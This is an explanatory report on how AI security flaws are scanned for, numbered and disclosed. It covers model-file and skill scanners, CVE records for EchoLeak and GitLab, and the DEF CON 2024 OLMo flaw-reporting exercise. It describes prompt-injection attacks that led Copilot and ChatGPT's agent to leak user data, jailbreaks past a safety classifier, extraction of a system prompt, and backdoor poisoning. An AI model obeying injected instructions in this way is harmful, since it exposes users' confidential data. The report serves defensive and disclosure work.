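*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners for eBay on 135 groups of artificial model files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one on only 67 groups. Treating an unfinished scan as a pass would have let in 48 malicious groups, and treating it as a failure would have rejected 20 harmless ones.

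In eBay's test, Promptfoo's ModelAudit returned a verdict in every case and caught all 70 malicious groups, but it flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Chhabria reports no false alarms in a final run on 100 real models. The two results are compatible because many of the harmless files in eBay's test deliberately used features that can run code. Lan and colleagues counted warnings about these files as false alarms because the files did nothing malicious, although they accept that a cautious company might want the warnings. The disagreement is about what the scanner should report. An engineer can determine what a particular file does by reading its instructions.

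### AI-Infra-Guard and the version of a server

Zhuque Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, makes a free scanner called AI-Infra-Guard that covers much more than model files. It looks for known flaws in AI servers, inspects add-ons for AI agents, attacks running agents through conversation and tests models with jailbreaks. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes each part.

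The server scan works much like Nmap and Nessus. AI-Infra-Guard requests a few pages from a server and compares them with 107 rules for recognising AI software. A page with the title "Dify", for example, indicates a platform for building agents. The scanner then sends another request to find the version, which it compares with 1,443 rules about known vulnerabilities in 75 products. If a rule covers versions below 0.8.0 and the server is running 0.7.2, the scanner lists the flaw, with its CVE number if it has one. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-Infra-Guard* that the tool covered more than 1,600 CVEs by September.

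AI projects often number their versions in odd ways, which makes this comparison harder. The program llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, and other projects label a release "latest". AI-Infra-Guard treats "latest" as higher than any numbered version, so a server that reports "latest" but hasn't been updated for a year won't match any rule of the form "below 0.8.0".

The developers told Zorz that false alarms in version matching are "purely a function of fingerprint accuracy", meaning how well the tool recognises the software. Their technical report gives other causes. When the scanner can't find a version, it lists all the flaws known for that product so as not to miss one, and 87 of its rules have no version condition. Even a correct match can mislead if the server doesn't use the vulnerable feature, as could happen with Tenable's version check for Heartbleed. But an administrator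 can resolve all these cases by looking at the server's version and settings. For some exposures, the tool makes such a check itself. For instance, it requests a configuration file and reports a problem only if the reply contains credentials.

### Judging what a skill is for

An agent skill is a package that teaches an AI agent a task, such as filing expense claims. It usually has a file of plain-language instructions and may include scripts. A tool server gives an agent functions it can call, such as searching a database, and describes each one in a sentence or two that the model reads. Many tool servers use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Both skills and tool servers can contain ordinary bugs, but their text can also be malicious. For example, the instructions for an expenses skill might tell the agent to copy every receipt to an outside address.

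No list of forbidden functions covers a sentence like that. A script that reads a file of passwords may be normal in a skill for managing settings but alarming in one that formats recipes. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) argues more generally that trust in a skill depends on its stated purpose, the access it requests and the setting in which an agent uses it. Derczynski and colleagues made a similar argument about policies for language models.

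AI-Infra-Guard therefore uses a language model to assess the skill. It first indexes the files and searches for suspicious patterns, such as a script that downloads and runs a program, but treats these only as clues. The language model then reads the relevant files, compares what they do with the skill's stated purpose, and classifies the skill as normal, suspicious or malicious. The scanner never runs the skill. Its rules are written descriptions of each kind of attack, with long lists of exceptions because language models used this way most often err by over-reporting.

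*AgentTrap* (2026) gives some reason to accept the extra uncertainty. On its 91 malicious and 50 harmless skills, a rule-based scanner from Cisco flagged 26 of the malicious ones and 5 of the harmless ones. The benchmark's own language model judge flagged 80 malicious and 2 harmless skills. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, flagged no skills.

The results for tool servers are more mixed. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested an earlier version of AI-Infra-Guard on malicious servers, with GPT-4o as the judge. The scanner scored from 0 to 10 out of 10, depending on the kind of attack. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents.

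The judge also reads text that an attacker may have written, so a skill can contain a prompt injection aimed at the scanner. The developers now separate the skill's text from their own instructions and tell the model to treat it as data. They call this "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". Maitre could add a missing function to picklescan's blocklist and confirm that the scanner caught it, but nobody can list all the wordings that might persuade a language model that a skill is harmless.

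### How Tencent measured 18.67 percent

Tencent Zhuque Lab reports that its scanner wrongly flagged between 1.20 and 18.67 percent of clean skills, depending on which language model it used to judge them. The figures come from SkillTrustBench, a test set that the lab made with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. According to the lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026), they started with 62,652 skills from public marketplaces, removed unsuitable ones, balanced the sample and added attacks to some of the rest, ending with 5,520 cases. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) divides these into 2,863 malicious, 1,014 suspicious and 1,643 normal cases.

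The published rates use only a tenth of these. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* specifies a fixed set of 556 cases, chosen to limit costs, of which 285 are malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. Malicious and suspicious skills both count as risky, and either verdict counts as a flag, so labelling a normal skill "suspicious" is as much of an error as labelling it "malicious". The 18.67 percent is 31 of the 166 normal skills. The other counts below are also calculated from the published rates.

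| Model used as judge | Clean skills flagged, of 166 | Risky skills missed, of 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | 1 |
| GPT 5.5 | 31 | 4 |

With 166 clean skills, the 95 percent range for GPT 5.5's false alarm rate runs from about 13 to 25 percent, so the second decimal place means little. The difference from Gemini 3.5 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. Every model was given the same files and written rules, so the table also shows how much a verdict on a skill depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 raised about a third as many false alarms as GPT 5.5 and missed fewer risky skills, so GPT 5.5's extra alarms did not make it more thorough.

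The highest rate, close to one in five, is the share of clean skills that were wrongly flagged, though Zorz interprets it as the share of flags that were wasted. GPT 5.5 raised 417 flags, of which 31, or 7 percent, were false. That share is low because 70 percent of the test cases were risky. In a marketplace where nearly all skills are clean, most of the flags would be false, just as most of garak's hits can be when real failures are rare.

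Other scanners would not necessarily settle the doubtful cases. Tencent Zhuque Lab cites a comparison of three kinds of scan on 67,453 skills from the marketplace ClawHub, in which 81.9 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three. The scans were partly looking for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* reports that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the marketplace classed as malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 14. However, SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the 25,504 skills classed as suspicious. The marketplace's classes are also automated verdicts, so these figures measure disagreement and can't show which scanner was right.

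### Inspecting a file and testing behaviour

Picklescan and garak are both called model scanners, but picklescan inspects a file to check what will happen when a computer loads it, while garak samples a model's behaviour to measure how often it gives certain kinds of answer. A clean result from one therefore doesn't predict the result from the other. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors removes any malicious loading code but leaves the weights unchanged, so the same jailbreaks still work. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes pickle flaws to the format and the loading software, not to the weights.

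Promptfoo's staff could use their product to test how a running application behaved but, as Chhabria recalls, had "no visibility" into whether the model files were safe to load. A malicious file could have taken over the computer before the first test prompt, and the model might still have passed every test.

Yang and colleagues distinguish more kinds of evidence. A tester can identify a known flaw from a server's version number and find hidden instructions by reading a skill. To learn whether a running agent gives away its system prompt, the tester has to converse with it, and measuring how well a model resists jailbreaks takes many attempts. They conclude that running more of the wrong kind of test doesn't help. For example, repeatedly scanning the server behind a shop's assistant won't show whether the assistant promises refunds.

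Skills fall between the two kinds of scan. The file is fixed, but one language model interprets it during the scan and another does so when an agent uses the skill. A skill's effect may also depend on what else is installed. *Scan Before You Install* examines skills that are harmless alone but cause damage together. A scanner that reads one skill at a time would miss these combinations.

Tools that test behaviour are ordinary software, so the old conventions apply to their code too. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Mozilla's 0DIN AI Scanner, which uses garak to test models, had a flaw (CVE-2026-41512) that could let a logged-in user run code in the part of the system that hosts the scanner. The flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.4.0, and version 1.4.1 fixed it.

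## CVE records for AI products: Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab

The flaws in picklescan received CVE numbers without much argument because each was a mistake in ordinary code. Prompt injection is harder to assign CVE numbers to because it depends partly on a model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in a document. Suppliers still publish CVE records for it, and the records for Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab differ greatly in what a customer can do with them.

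### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider make Copilot leak confidential material by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email contained instructions worded like a request to its human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other documents, follow the instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

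According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, an attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the chat history, any files it had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, so the known leaks are the researchers' demonstrations.

Disclosure went more smoothly than it had for Heartbleed. Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies disclosed it publicly on 11 June.

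Reddy and Gujral give only a partial account of the repair. Microsoft reportedly began removing some kinds of links and images from incoming material and added options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Both changes limit what reaches the model, but they would not make it less likely to follow an instruction that does reach it.

This fits Microsoft's general approach, which treats prompt injection as an inherent risk of modern language models and doesn't rely on blocking every attempt (Microsoft, 2025). Some of its defences, such as filters, only make an attack less likely to work, while others rule out a particular result. For example, if Copilot's interface cannot load images from outside addresses, an email cannot get data out by that route, however it is worded. Microsoft compares this to the protections in ordinary software that stop attackers from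 exploiting a memory bug even though the bug remains. It counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as a leak.

An earlier case suggests that blocking one way of leaking data does little to change the model. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot leak from February 2024, in which instructions injected through an email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Six months later, Aim Security used the same tendency to follow instructions in emails to extract data without a click.

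### A record without version numbers

The public database GCVE (2025) reproduces the full record for EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711. The record describes the flaw in one sentence, as "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" that lets an attacker obtain information over a network. The field for affected versions contains only a dash. A tag marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. The CVE rules require this tag when a product runs only on its supplier's servers.

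A Copilot customer can't check a version number or scan the server before and after an upgrade, as an administrator dealing with Heartbleed could. The record doesn't give the date of the repair, so a customer can't tell from it when the exposure ended. The only signs that Microsoft fixed the flaw are a "patch" label on the link to its advisory and a two-letter code in the scoring details.

The record still has some use for a security team, which learns from it that an outsider could have obtained internal material before June 2025 and may decide to give Copilot access to less. Aim Security mentions two ways to do that which are not in the CVE record: labels that keep Copilot away from sensitive files and a setting that makes it ignore outside email. The record's title doesn't identify the flaw either, because Microsoft's later *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*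 has the same title. The later record also requires no action from customers.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5. The NVD's analysts gave the same answers as for Heartbleed, so the formula produced the same score. Microsoft's analysts added a small loss of integrity and judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component. Both rated the attack's complexity as low, which means it should work repeatedly. That is a strong claim for an attack that requires Copilot to retrieve the right email and then obey it, and the record contains no success rate to support it.

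### The GitLab record

GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and keep "issues", which are notes about bugs and tasks. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), includes the record for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab's Enterprise Edition that could let an attacker use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue.

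This record looks much more like the one for Heartbleed. It lists the affected versions as 16.0 to before 17.6.5, 17.7 to before 17.7.4, and 17.8 to before 17.8.2. The remedy is to upgrade to 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2. GitLab (2025) released these versions on 12 February and urged everyone who ran their own installation to upgrade immediately. It had already updated its hosted service, GitLab.com, so users of that service, like Copilot's customers, had nothing to install.

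People who hadn't seen the original report could use the record too. Debian, a free operating system, includes a version of GitLab among its packages. Debian's page *CVE-2024-3303* lists that package as not affected, because the flaw is specific to the Enterprise Edition.

Outsiders can't find out what GitLab changed, because the record links to GitLab's own discussion and the finder's report, and both pages require permission. GitLab may have rewritten the prompt, restricted what the AI feature could read or blocked the route for sending data out. The record doesn't name the model either. An administrator who sees version 17.8.2 knows that GitLab's fix is installed, but not whether the model would still follow a similar instruction. It probably would, since this kind of upgrade replaces the code around a model without retraining it.

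The score of 6.4 is also hard to interpret. The description mentions only reading a private issue, yet the analysts entered a high loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter data. With no loss of integrity, the score would be 4.8. The restricted pages presumably contain the details that might explain the choice. GitLab reserved the CVE number on 4 April 2024, after a researcher reported the flaw through its bug bounty programme, but customers waited more than ten months for it to publish the record.

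### CWE-1427, a category for prompt injection

GitLab filed its flaw under CWE-1427, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of types of weakness. CVE records use the CWE to classify the cause of a vulnerability. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish from the developer's instructions. An employee of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and it includes parts of two proposals from 2023.

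Under this definition, the fault lies in how the product constructs prompts. The word "neutralization" in the title comes from older kinds of injection, where a programmer can mark text as data so that a database never runs it as a command. According to the entry, however, a model often has no way to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

CIRCL counted 29 records under CWE-1427 by mid-November 2026. The count excludes the prompt injection vulnerability EchoLeak, which Microsoft filed under CWE-74, the general category for injection. Microsoft's choice is defensible because, under the guidance for CWE-1427, jailbreaks and third-party instructions that a product should not have trusted may belong in a different category.

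The records under CWE-1427 vary in precision. One covers DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool, and traces the flaw to a single function in a single file, as one could with Heartbleed. It also identifies the code change that fixed the flaw. A record for the programming tool Windsurf describes a malicious file name that ends up in the prompt, and it names the model the testers used, which matters because a different model might have ignored the file name. A third record concerns OpsTree's monitoring product REMS, whose chat assistant revealed its hidden system prompt to logged-in users who told it to ignore its rules.

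| Product | Affected versions | Fixed version | Model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | none given | none given | no |
| GitLab Enterprise Edition | three ranges from 16.0 | 17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 | no |
| Windsurf | 1.10.7 | none given | yes |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | 2.0 to 2.52.0 | 2.53.0 | no |
| OpsTree REMS | up to 1.0.0 | none given | no |

The REMS case is close to a jailbreak, since the attacker is a user who gets the assistant to ignore its instructions. The security company VulnCheck gave it a CVE number anyway, with a score of 5.3 under CVSS version 4 and 4.3 under version 3.

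### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should be assigned to applications and to the frameworks that load models, and almost never to the models themselves. It sorts the proposals for model CVEs into three groups. The first covers faults in the surrounding software, and NVIDIA would assign the CVE to that software. The second covers tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would leave to supply chain checks. The third covers statistical properties that all models share to some degree, such as memorising parts of the training data.

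NVIDIA compares jailbreaking a model to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website passes it to the database without checking it. The database runs the command as it was built to do, so the website gets the CVE number. In NVIDIA's view, a jailbroken model is also computing its output as trained, and the application should have controlled access or caught the malicious input.

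NVIDIA proposes asking two questions about any suggested CVE for a model. The first is whether the model failed at its intended inference function, computing outputs from inputs, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. A number for one model adds nothing if every model is open to the same kind of attack. NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases.

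NVIDIA makes one exception, for poisoned training data. An attacker who plants malicious examples in the data can create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the finished model misbehave. Because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and avoid, NVIDIA accepts that a CVE may be justified, although it often prefers supply chain measures here too.

The comparison with SQL injection works fairly well for EchoLeak, because Microsoft could prevent the leak without changing the model's tendency to follow instructions in text. But a website's programmers can reliably separate data from commands, and no one can yet do that for a language model. The CVE Program has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality. Each product gets its own CVE number if it failed to use that functionality in a secure way that was available,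 but if no secure way exists, the functionality gets a single number. A single number for models following instructions in text would not be useful. Microsoft's defences suggest that applications have a secure option for at least some harms, and to that extent the rule supports NVIDIA's position.

Under another rule, which supports NVIDIA more directly, getting past a detector should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Evading Copilot's injection filter would therefore not normally have received a CVE number without the leak that followed. However, NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition omits "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate a security policy, and a model's behaviour could qualify.

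### One defect in one model

A made-up case tests the argument better than jailbreaks do. Suppose release 2.1 of a publicly downloadable model has an accidental defect. If a document contains a particular meaningless string, the model repeats everything else in its context, including confidential text. This happens in 198 of 200 attempts. Releases 2.0 and 2.2 never do it in 200 attempts, and the developers trace the defect to a batch of corrupted training data.

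The answer to NVIDIA's second question is clearly yes, because the problem is unique to release 2.1 and a CVE number would help users recognise it and move to 2.2. The answer to the first depends on what "intended" means. If a model's intended function is to compute whatever its weights determine, no model can fail, not even a deliberately poisoned one. If it is what the developers wanted the model to do, release 2.1 has failed, and confidential text leaks as a result. Only the second meaning is consistent with NVIDIA's own exception.

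That exception covers only deliberate poisoning, so it excludes this accident. But users of release 2.1 need the same information whether the defect was deliberate or accidental. The CVE definition doesn't require intent, and Heartbleed was also an accident. NVIDIA's two questions therefore don't fully support its conclusion. They give a good reason not to assign CVE numbers to weaknesses that all models share, but they don't rule out assigning one to a model with a defect of its own.

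NVIDIA could point out that an application can remove the string before the model sees it. But the application's developer first has to know about the string, and CVE records exist to provide that kind of information.

A more serious difficulty is deciding which products are affected. People retrain and compress downloadable models and publish the results under new names. A program that contains OpenSSL's faulty function has Heartbleed unless someone has disabled the feature, but a retrained copy of release 2.1 might have the defect, a weaker form of it or neither, so someone would have to test each copy. Calling a release "unaffected" would also be a weaker claim than it is for OpenSSL, because even with no leaks in 200 attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on release 2.2's leak rate is about 1.5 percent, and that bound applies only to that one string. A useful record would have to include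 the version, the settings and the number of attempts.

### The case for more identifiers

Some security companies want the CVE system to cover more of AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within established frameworks such as the CVE Program. Zafran argues that AI problems take longer to fix after they are discovered because they lack identifiers like those in the CVE system. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in a fuller catalogue.

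EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw give this argument mixed support. Microsoft fixed Copilot before the CVE number became public, so publishing it cannot have led anyone else to act sooner. Thousands of GitLab administrators may have needed to install the fix, and a shared name and version list are useful for that. A CVE number seems to help most when someone other than the supplier has to act.

Under the CVE rules, a numbering authority (CNA) that has made a good-faith effort and still can't decide whether something is a vulnerability should assign it a number, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. CNAs should also assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, so the CVE system could take in many model defects that nobody knows how to repair.

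The CVE Program's capacity is a reason for caution. Katie Noble, a member of its board, told the DEF CON conference in August that the program could not keep up with the flood of new vulnerabilities (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). One jailbreak can be worded in hundreds of ways, and the rule of one CVE number per independently fixable fault barely helps decide how many faults those wordings represent.

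### OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. In its policy of 20 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other ways around its content policies, and asks people to report these through separate channels. It agrees with NVIDIA on these exclusions, but it also excludes much that NVIDIA would include, because it generally will not reserve CVE numbers for faults on its own servers. It issues them for exploitable, important vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve.

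Under these rules, a flaw like GitLab's would get a record, but one like EchoLeak, which Microsoft gave a public record and a critical score, generally would not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a comparable case at OpenAI in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a user's Gmail inbox and send it to an outside address. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. OpenAI's later policy would normally leave such a flaw out of the CVE list.

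OpenAI's policy keeps a crowded list free of records that nobody can act on. Its drawback is clearest in ShadowLeak, where the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company could have searched its own computers and network logs without finding any trace of the theft. Such customers depend on the supplier to tell them, by a CVE record or in some other way.

The policy is also in tension with the CVE rules. A CNA should publish and number a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm *or* if other people need to act, and EchoLeak met only the first condition. CNAs also may not refuse a number solely because a product runs in the cloud. OpenAI's use of "generally" allows exceptions. A finder who has already published a server-side fault can also take the case up the CVE hierarchy, because the rules treat a CNA's advance statement that it won't assign numbers as a refusal.

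### The working group's unpublished playbook

Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI differ on which AI flaws qualify for a CVE number, so common guidance would help. According to Zafran, the CVE Program set up an AI Working Group in August 2024 to decide which aspects of AI systems should qualify.

The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program, heard in January 2025 that the group was drafting a document on the subject. Once the board agreed on it, the document would shape the program's guidance to its CNAs. Board members also supported a blog post about the group's findings, partly so that formal guidance would not surprise anyone.

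By 1 October, the draft had become a playbook for organisations that release products with AI features. According to the CVE Board's minutes from that day, it concentrated on prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The board had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. Members also supported a plan to put worked examples of CVE assignments on the program's website.

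The program does not appear to have published the playbook by early December 2026, more than two years after the group began, so CNAs still have to rely on the general rules. The program's most visible AI work in 2026 was instead on using AI to find bugs. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial under which OpenAI and Anthropic can assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities that their models find in other suppliers' software.

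### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to count the AI-related records published from 2021 to 2025. About 128,000 records were too many for one person to read, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents in which one part classifies each record and another criticises the result. The system sorted records into three categories. "AI Supply Chain" covers conventional vulnerabilities in the software that AI depends on, such as a flaw in a program that loads models. "Adversarial AI" covers attacks on the AI itself, which the system sorted further using a classification from the US standards agency NIST. "Non-AI" covers everything else.

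| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| Both together | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the rounded shares. About two-thirds of the AI-related records described conventional faults, which fits the working group's remark that most problems lie outside the model. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024.

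The smaller category is sensitive to classification errors, for the same reason that rare failures are a problem for garak's detectors. Nearly 126,000 of the records were unrelated to AI. If the system had wrongly labelled one in 200 of those as adversarial, it would have added about 630 false cases, almost as many as the whole category contains. The descriptions also contain little information for a classifier to use. EchoLeak's, for example, is a single sentence. Maugeri recommends more detailed records and using outside sources such as full advisories.

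Even a perfect classifier could count only the flaws that CNAs had agreed to give CVE IDs. OpenAI sends jailbreak reports elsewhere and generally doesn't assign IDs to faults on its servers, so the 0.52 percent figure is very weak evidence of how often people make language models fail.

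## Reporting flaws in the model itself: the DEF CON 2024 exercise

Most failures of the model itself fall outside the CVE system, so someone who finds one needs another way to report it. In August 2024, the AI Village tried such a method at DEF CON. Visitors filed reports about failures in a language model, and people responsible for the model's safety accepted or rejected each one, as a software supplier would.

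### Coordinated flaw disclosure

The exercise tested a procedure from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), which defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope" of a model's design. The intent is what the developer wants the model to do and how well. The scope sets limits, including known problems that the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. Both belong in the model card, the public document describing the model. For example, the developer of a malware detector might promise to miss no more than 10 percent of malicious files, but exclude files that attackers have disguised in a certain way.

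The CVE rules apply one definition of a vulnerability to every product. Under coordinated flaw disclosure, the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another, depending on each model's policy, which outsiders can read in the model card. Derczynski and colleagues similarly wrote that a model without a policy has no failure mode.

Flaw reports usually have to show a rate of failure, because developers and users expect models to make some mistakes. If a spam filter misses one email, its developer learns little. Even thousands of missed emails may lead only to a small addition to the training data, but a simple method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues allow for failures so serious that a single case is enough. They also let users submit a single example, but the developer can reject a report on statistical grounds.

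The developer first checks that the examples support the claim, then compares the claim with the model card. If the developer rejects the claim, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data. If the developer accepts the report, the examples become tests for later versions, since a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

The weak point is that developers write the model cards, so they can limit what counts as a flaw by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues cite the card for Mistral's base model as too sparse for the procedure. They suggest that any use of a general-purpose model should come into scope once enough people rely on that use, but they don't specify how many.

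### Two days of reports about OLMo

The model at DEF CON was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), combined with WildGuard, Ai2's safety classifier. Staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the vendor panel's side. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the panel paid $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

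According to the deliberately ambitious model card, OLMo would support all common uses of a language model and WildGuard would prevent harmful ones. Participants earned bounties by showing that the card needed to change. The organisers used AI Village's *Rubric*, which they called a crude CVSS for the event, to judge whether a report described a violation of the card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour and whether the data supported the argument. Challenging a published test result required stronger evidence.

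Most participants tried to get past WildGuard, and many submitted a single prompt that had worked. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that one such prompt proves little, because a tester needs only about 100 attempts to find a failure in a system that behaves properly 99 percent of the time. After half a day, the organisers raised the bounty for a change to the card from $50 to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt. They rejudged all the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. The panel then stopped paying the $50 bounty for jailbreaks because participants could mass-produce them.

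One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the panel turned down his individual jailbreaks and again when it stopped paying for them. After several discussions with the panel, he produced more systematic evidence and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in all, nearly a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, though this is a guess about one person.

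A researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for the best single report and recounts the experience in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The researcher asked OLMo to summarise laws that do not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" for Nevada. OLMo described the bill in detail and gave it a number. The answers were easy to judge, as with garak's questions about prime numbers, because any summary of an imaginary law had to be wrong.

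The first version of this report contained eight prompts and the success rate of each. The panel asked for 20 prompts, and the winner added 12 more. Ai2 then changed the card to warn that the model may accidentally give professional advice, which is no substitute for a qualified professional.

### Turning a screenshot into a report

Suppose a developer promises in a model card that its model will decline at least 95 percent of requests for medicine doses. A parent has a screenshot of the model recommending a dose for a child. The screenshot shows only that the model can fail, which the 95 percent figure already allows for.

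To check for a flaw, a tester first writes down a specific claim, here that the model gives doses for children much more often than the card allows. The tester then writes 200 different questions about children's doses. The medicines come from a published list, so the choice doesn't depend on which questions get a dose from the model. The tester sends each question once to the same version of the model, at its normal settings, and does the same with 200 matching questions about adults. Two people read all 400 answers.

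Suppose the model gives a dose in 46 of the answers about children (23 percent) and 8 of the answers about adults (4 percent). Allowing for chance, the rate for children is probably between 18 and 29 percent, far above the 5 percent in the card. The report would quote the card's claim and give the model version, date, settings, source of the questions, all 400 answers with the readers' verdicts, and a proposed correction to the card.

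Testers have to report the answers that did not fail as well as those that did. Someone who sends 1,000 questions to a model with a failure rate of exactly 5 percent can expect about 50 alarming screenshots, even though the model is performing as promised. The DEF CON software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts that produced no failure.

The developer could still object that the promise covers all requests for doses. If only one request in twenty concerns a child, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 23 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.95 percent, so the card is correct. The tester would then have to argue that the card should give a separate figure for children. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* encouraged reports of this kind, because an average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. But a tester who checks enough groups will find one with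 a worse rate, and statistics can't determine which differences deserve a warning. The DEF CON prize winner wondered whether a lower refusal rate for toxic questions about left-handed people would justify changing a card.

### What went wrong for the vendor panel

While reading reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. Participants had not known about this setup, which made jailbreaks easier. Many of the reports therefore gave as much information about the connection as about either model. A model card for OLMo alone could not have described the behaviour people were testing, so McGregor and colleagues want developers to document whole systems.

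The software gave participants no way to label answers as safe or unsafe, and its automatic scores caused more confusion than they resolved. In several reports, the participant's argument did not match the data. The panel also struggled to decide what was harmful, which could depend on the user's purpose or on local law and custom. On the second day, the organisers accepted only reports in English, because the judges had trouble with answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. This rule made judging easier but excluded a known weakness, since the CSET researcher had won a first bounty with a jailbreak that switched between languages.

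McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review. Judging one can also require specialists, and the panel was lucky to have legal experts available. McGregor and colleagues recommend that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use exclude that use from the card and train the model to refuse it.

Ai2 added a sentence about legal advice to the model card. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two incidents in which lawyers gave courts invented cases. They offer no evidence for this, and the sentence doesn't help a lawyer who never reads the card. Unlike a patch, it also doesn't change the model. The exercise may have improved later models, however, because participants found jailbreaks that Ai2 had not known about.

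### A standard form for flaw reports

In 2024, a workshop on outside testing of AI called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes and better ways to share information. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces the reporting tool FLARE-AI to that workshop. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool and compares 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while a MITRE form has 53. Most systems collect the model's name but not other details that developers need, such as its version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

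Reporters using FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. Even possessing such images as evidence can be a crime, so the tool directs those reports to the authorities. For other flaws, reporters fill in six required fields and can complete up to 30. The required fields identify and describe the problem, and the optional ones cover details such as the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates and plans for publication.

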